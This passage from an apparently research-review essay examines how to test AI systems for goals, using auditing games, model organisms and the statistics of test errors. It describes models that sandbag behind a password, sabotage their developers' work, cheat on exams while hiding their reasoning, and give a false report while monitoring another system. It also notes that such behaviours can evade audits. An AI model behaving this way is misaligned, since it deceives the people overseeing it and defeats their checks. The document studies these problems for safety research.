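Many of these behaviours aren't goals. One model gets peppier as a conversation goes on, which doesn't seem to serve any purpose. Another steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it. This is much closer to a goal, but the model might only have learned a set of warm phrases. To use it as a reference system for goals, someone would have to show that it finds new ways to win the user's affection when the usual ones fail.

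### Systems known to lack goals

Every AuditBench model has something planted in it, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* for this reason. Two of their five models sandbagged, or hid their abilities, by doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but their makers could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models.

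Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that weren't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that weren't trained to do so. A human auditor, helped by an AI agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores identified only one saboteur, because the examples that showed sabotage got lost among thousands of transcripts.

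The innocent models in both games lacked only what the researchers had planted in the others. One of Anthropic's innocent models gave a false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Nobody knows whether these models have other goals, so researchers can't use them to check a test for whether a model has any goals at all.

Small goal-free systems would be the easiest to build. Researchers could fill in a table of moves for a simple game at random, train a network to reproduce it, and check the network's move in every position. Since the moves serve no purpose, training would not favor a network that pursues one. But a test that distinguished this network from one trained to win might be detecting only skill. Researchers would therefore also need networks that play well without aiming to win, like the program that looks up good moves in a table, and would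 have to confirm that these networks keep making the same moves when the rules are reversed.

Nobody can write out such a table for a language model. A more practical approach is to train two copies of one model to try to win the user's affection. One copy learns from conversations in which the assistant changes tactics whenever one fails, and the other from conversations in which it repeats the same tactic even when it fails. Both may have other goals from their earlier training, but a test for this goal should give different results for the two copies.

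### Goals that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason in writing about doing so, and may therefore be harder to catch than one that started sandbagging by accident.

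The way researchers train a reference system can also affect which tests work on it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 models that had each learned a hidden rule for making decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by imitating target answers. They trained new versions to follow the same rules by showing them pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning was easy to tell from the base model's. The new training repaired much of this damage. The success of one common tool for reading a rule from a model's activations improved most where general abilities improved most. A test that fails on a damaged reference system might therefore work on an undamaged one.

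Wang and colleagues recommend checking three things in a reference system: that it reliably shows the planted behaviour, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its writing and activations otherwise look normal. To limit the damage, they average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

The formula gives the original model at *q* = 0 and the fully trained one at *q* = 1. Varying *q* could therefore supply a graded series of reference systems. If the planted behaviour grew steadily more common as *q* increased, a good measure of that goal should also rise.

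When a goal arises by itself, researchers don't know in advance what it is, but they can sometimes find out afterwards, as they did in CoinRun by moving the coin. Suppose one group trains a hundred networks in games where two goals always coincide. It gives the networks to auditors, who can examine their activations but can run them only in the original games. The auditors record which goal they think each network has. The first group then separates the two goals and observes which one each network pursues. This would be a fair test of mechanistic methods, because behaviour in the original games can't show which goal a network has.

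### What a 90% test is worth

Suppose researchers had such a collection and found a test that was right 90% of the time, both for systems with goals and for systems without them. The table shows what would happen if developers used the test on 1,000 new systems.

| Systems with goals | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Rightly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Share of flagged systems without goals | Share of cleared systems with goals |
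| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 10 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 1.2% | 50% |

If one system in ten has goals, half of the systems the test flags as goal-directed don't have goals. If half of all systems have goals, 10% of the systems that pass the test also have them. Nobody knows which row describes real systems. If Shah is right that very capable systems will be goal-directed by default, the last row may be the closest, and a system that passed would have a 50% chance of having goals.

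A developer who promises customers a system without goals, and anyone that system might harm, should worry most about a test clearing a system that has goals. A false alarm means a delay or another training run for the developer. She could run a second test and release only systems that pass both. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, only 9 of the 900 systems with goals in the last row would pass both, along with 81 of the 100 without, so the share of cleared systems with goals would fall from 50% to 10%. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a system that could hide its goal from one test might well hide it from the other.

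Researchers who compare training methods can live with both kinds of error, if they know how common the errors are. With this test,

share flagged = 0.1 + 0.8 × share with goals.

If a new training method reduced the true share from 50% to 20%, the flagged share would fall from 50% to 26%, and a researcher could work back from 26% to 20%. But this correction doesn't show which systems have the goals, so it doesn't help a developer with a single system to release.

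To establish that a test is this good, researchers need more reference systems than most games provide. A test that caught only 90% of systems with goals would have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a perfect score on 29 would be decent evidence that a test catches at least 90%. Measuring false alarms equally well would take another 29 systems without goals. The Anthropic audit caught three saboteurs out of three, but an auditor who missed 63% of saboteurs on average would still catch all three about 5% of the time. AuditBench is much larger, but its 56 models share one base model and 14 behaviours, so they don't count as 56 independent trials.

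### Experiments on causes

Researchers could use a test whose errors are known to find out what makes a system goal-directed. They would train groups of networks that differ in only one factor, then compare how many networks in each group have goals and how strongly they pursue them. The table gives one possible comparison for each of four factors.

| Factor | One group | The other group | What could mislead |
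| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward horizon | Actions get credit for the next step | Actions get credit for the whole task | The first group may simply be less able |
| Objective | Predict moves in recorded games | Win the games | The predictors may imitate players who have goals |
| Data | The coin is always at the end | The coin can be anywhere | The groups may have different goals, equally strong |
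| Architecture | No memory between moves | Memory between moves | Memory also gives more time to compute |

The problem with ability affects every row, and it already arose in the MONA camera experiment. Researchers could address it by comparing networks that perform equally well on the task, even if one group needed longer training. If no such matches exist because the more goal-directed networks are always more capable, that would be an important result for a developer who hopes for ability without goals.

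Each group also needs many networks, because the same training can produce different results from different random starting points. Suppose one method produces goal-directed networks half the time and the other does so 20% of the time. Researchers would need about 40 networks per group with a perfect test, and over 60 with the 90% test, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

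Training dozens of systems is affordable in small game worlds. Training dozens of language models from scratch would cost far too much, but fine-tuning dozens is feasible, and Sheshadri and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have both done it. Fine-tuning experiments could show how the last stage of training affects goals, but not how much a model had already picked up from human writing.

Measuring goal-directedness throughout training, rather than only at the end, could show whether goals appear gradually or suddenly, and whether they appear before or after skill at the task. To do this, researchers could save copies of the system at regular intervals, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network. If skill came first, a developer might be able to stop training before goals appeared.

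### Removing a goal and keeping it away

The next experiment would be to try to remove a known goal from a network. The treated model should stop pursuing the goal on its own initiative but still be able to pursue it when asked. For example, a model that no longer tries to win users' affection should still be able to write a warm letter for a shy customer. If its letters are worse after treatment, that decline is part of the loss in ability.

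Training can easily hide something in a model without removing it. The AuditBench models confessed far less often after training against confessions, but they kept their behaviours. So researchers shouldn't judge a treatment by the same test they used to train the model. In the sandbagging game, all the sandbagging models showed their full abilities on a kind of question after training on one correct answer. Taylor and colleagues were studying abilities, but a hidden goal might come back just as quickly.

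Developers could check whether a goal has been removed by teaching it to the model again. Suppose the treated model relearns the goal from 10 examples, while a matched model that never had it needs 1,000. Much of what produced the goal must then still be in the treated model, and a little training after release could accidentally bring it back. If both models need about 1,000 examples, the goal was probably removed.

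Researchers could try this on a model like the one in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained to cheat in exams when the prompt gives an answer away. Its training examples showed it noticing the planted answer partway through its reasoning, deciding to use it and hiding this. It then chose the planted answer on 70.3% of new questions that contained such a clue. Because researchers know exactly what triggers the cheating, they could remove the behavior, train the model on unrelated work for a while, and test whether the cheating returned. Even with this model, they would first have to establish whether it has high marks as a goal or has only learned to copy answers given in the prompt.

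### Work already proposed or funded

Some of this work is under way. Project Telos, led by Mario Giulianelli at University College London, aims to develop a general method for determining which goals a system has and how strongly it pursues them. The project produced the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. It plans four stages of behavioural tests, from simple navigation to mazes that change partway through and goals that conflict. The researchers also examine the model's internals.

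Even the simplest stage raised difficulties. In one grid, the model's choices on two neighbouring squares pointed at each other, so an agent following them would have walked back and forth forever. The researchers ask how close to the best route a system must come to count as goal-directed. They hope to move on to more realistic settings, such as cybersecurity tasks.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a programme to measure, locate and control the representations of goals inside AI systems. If changing a stored goal changed what the model pursued in many different tasks, that would be good evidence that the goal had been measured and located correctly. The simulations that Rajcic and Søgaard propose could complement measurements made throughout training.

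Some funding is also available for research on causes. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, calls for work on why current training and safety methods still produce models with "effective goals that fail under distribution shift", and for measurements and interventions that work beyond a single case. It offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, over one to three years. That would pay for many small matched networks, though applicants can choose other subjects within the call.

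### Which goals, or any at all?

In its call, Schmidt Sciences assumes that models learn goals of some kind and asks why they learn bad ones. Project Telos likewise aims to find out which goals a system has and to what extent. On this view, asking whether a system has any goals is a distraction, because a developer needs to know whether her model is trying to help the customer or sabotage the company, and both are goals. Most customers want a system that pursues their goals. The remedy also depends on what the goal is, as the dispute over shutdown showed.

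It is also much harder to measure progress on telling whether a system has any goals than on finding particular hidden ones. Auditors have found some hidden objectives, and researchers can plant more to practise on, but nobody has a large model known to have no goals.

Xu and Rivera take the other side, calling coherent, goal-directed behavior a "key prerequisite" for pursuing unintended goals. If a system doesn't behave this way, a search for its hidden goal will produce only false leads. AuditBench's auditor made ten guesses about every model, and at least some would be wrong even in a successful audit. A developer auditing a real model would have no answer key, so she would have to investigate all ten. If she confirmed none, she still wouldn't know whether the auditor had missed a hidden goal.

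For a company that sells agents, knowing which goals a system has is more useful than knowing whether it has any, and research on the first question probably deserves most of the funding for now. That research also helps with the second question, since most tests for whether a system has goals start from a list of candidate goals. But someone who wants a monitor with no stake in what it monitors would also need evidence that the system has no goals, including goals nobody thought to list. No auditing game so far has measured how well anyone can establish that.
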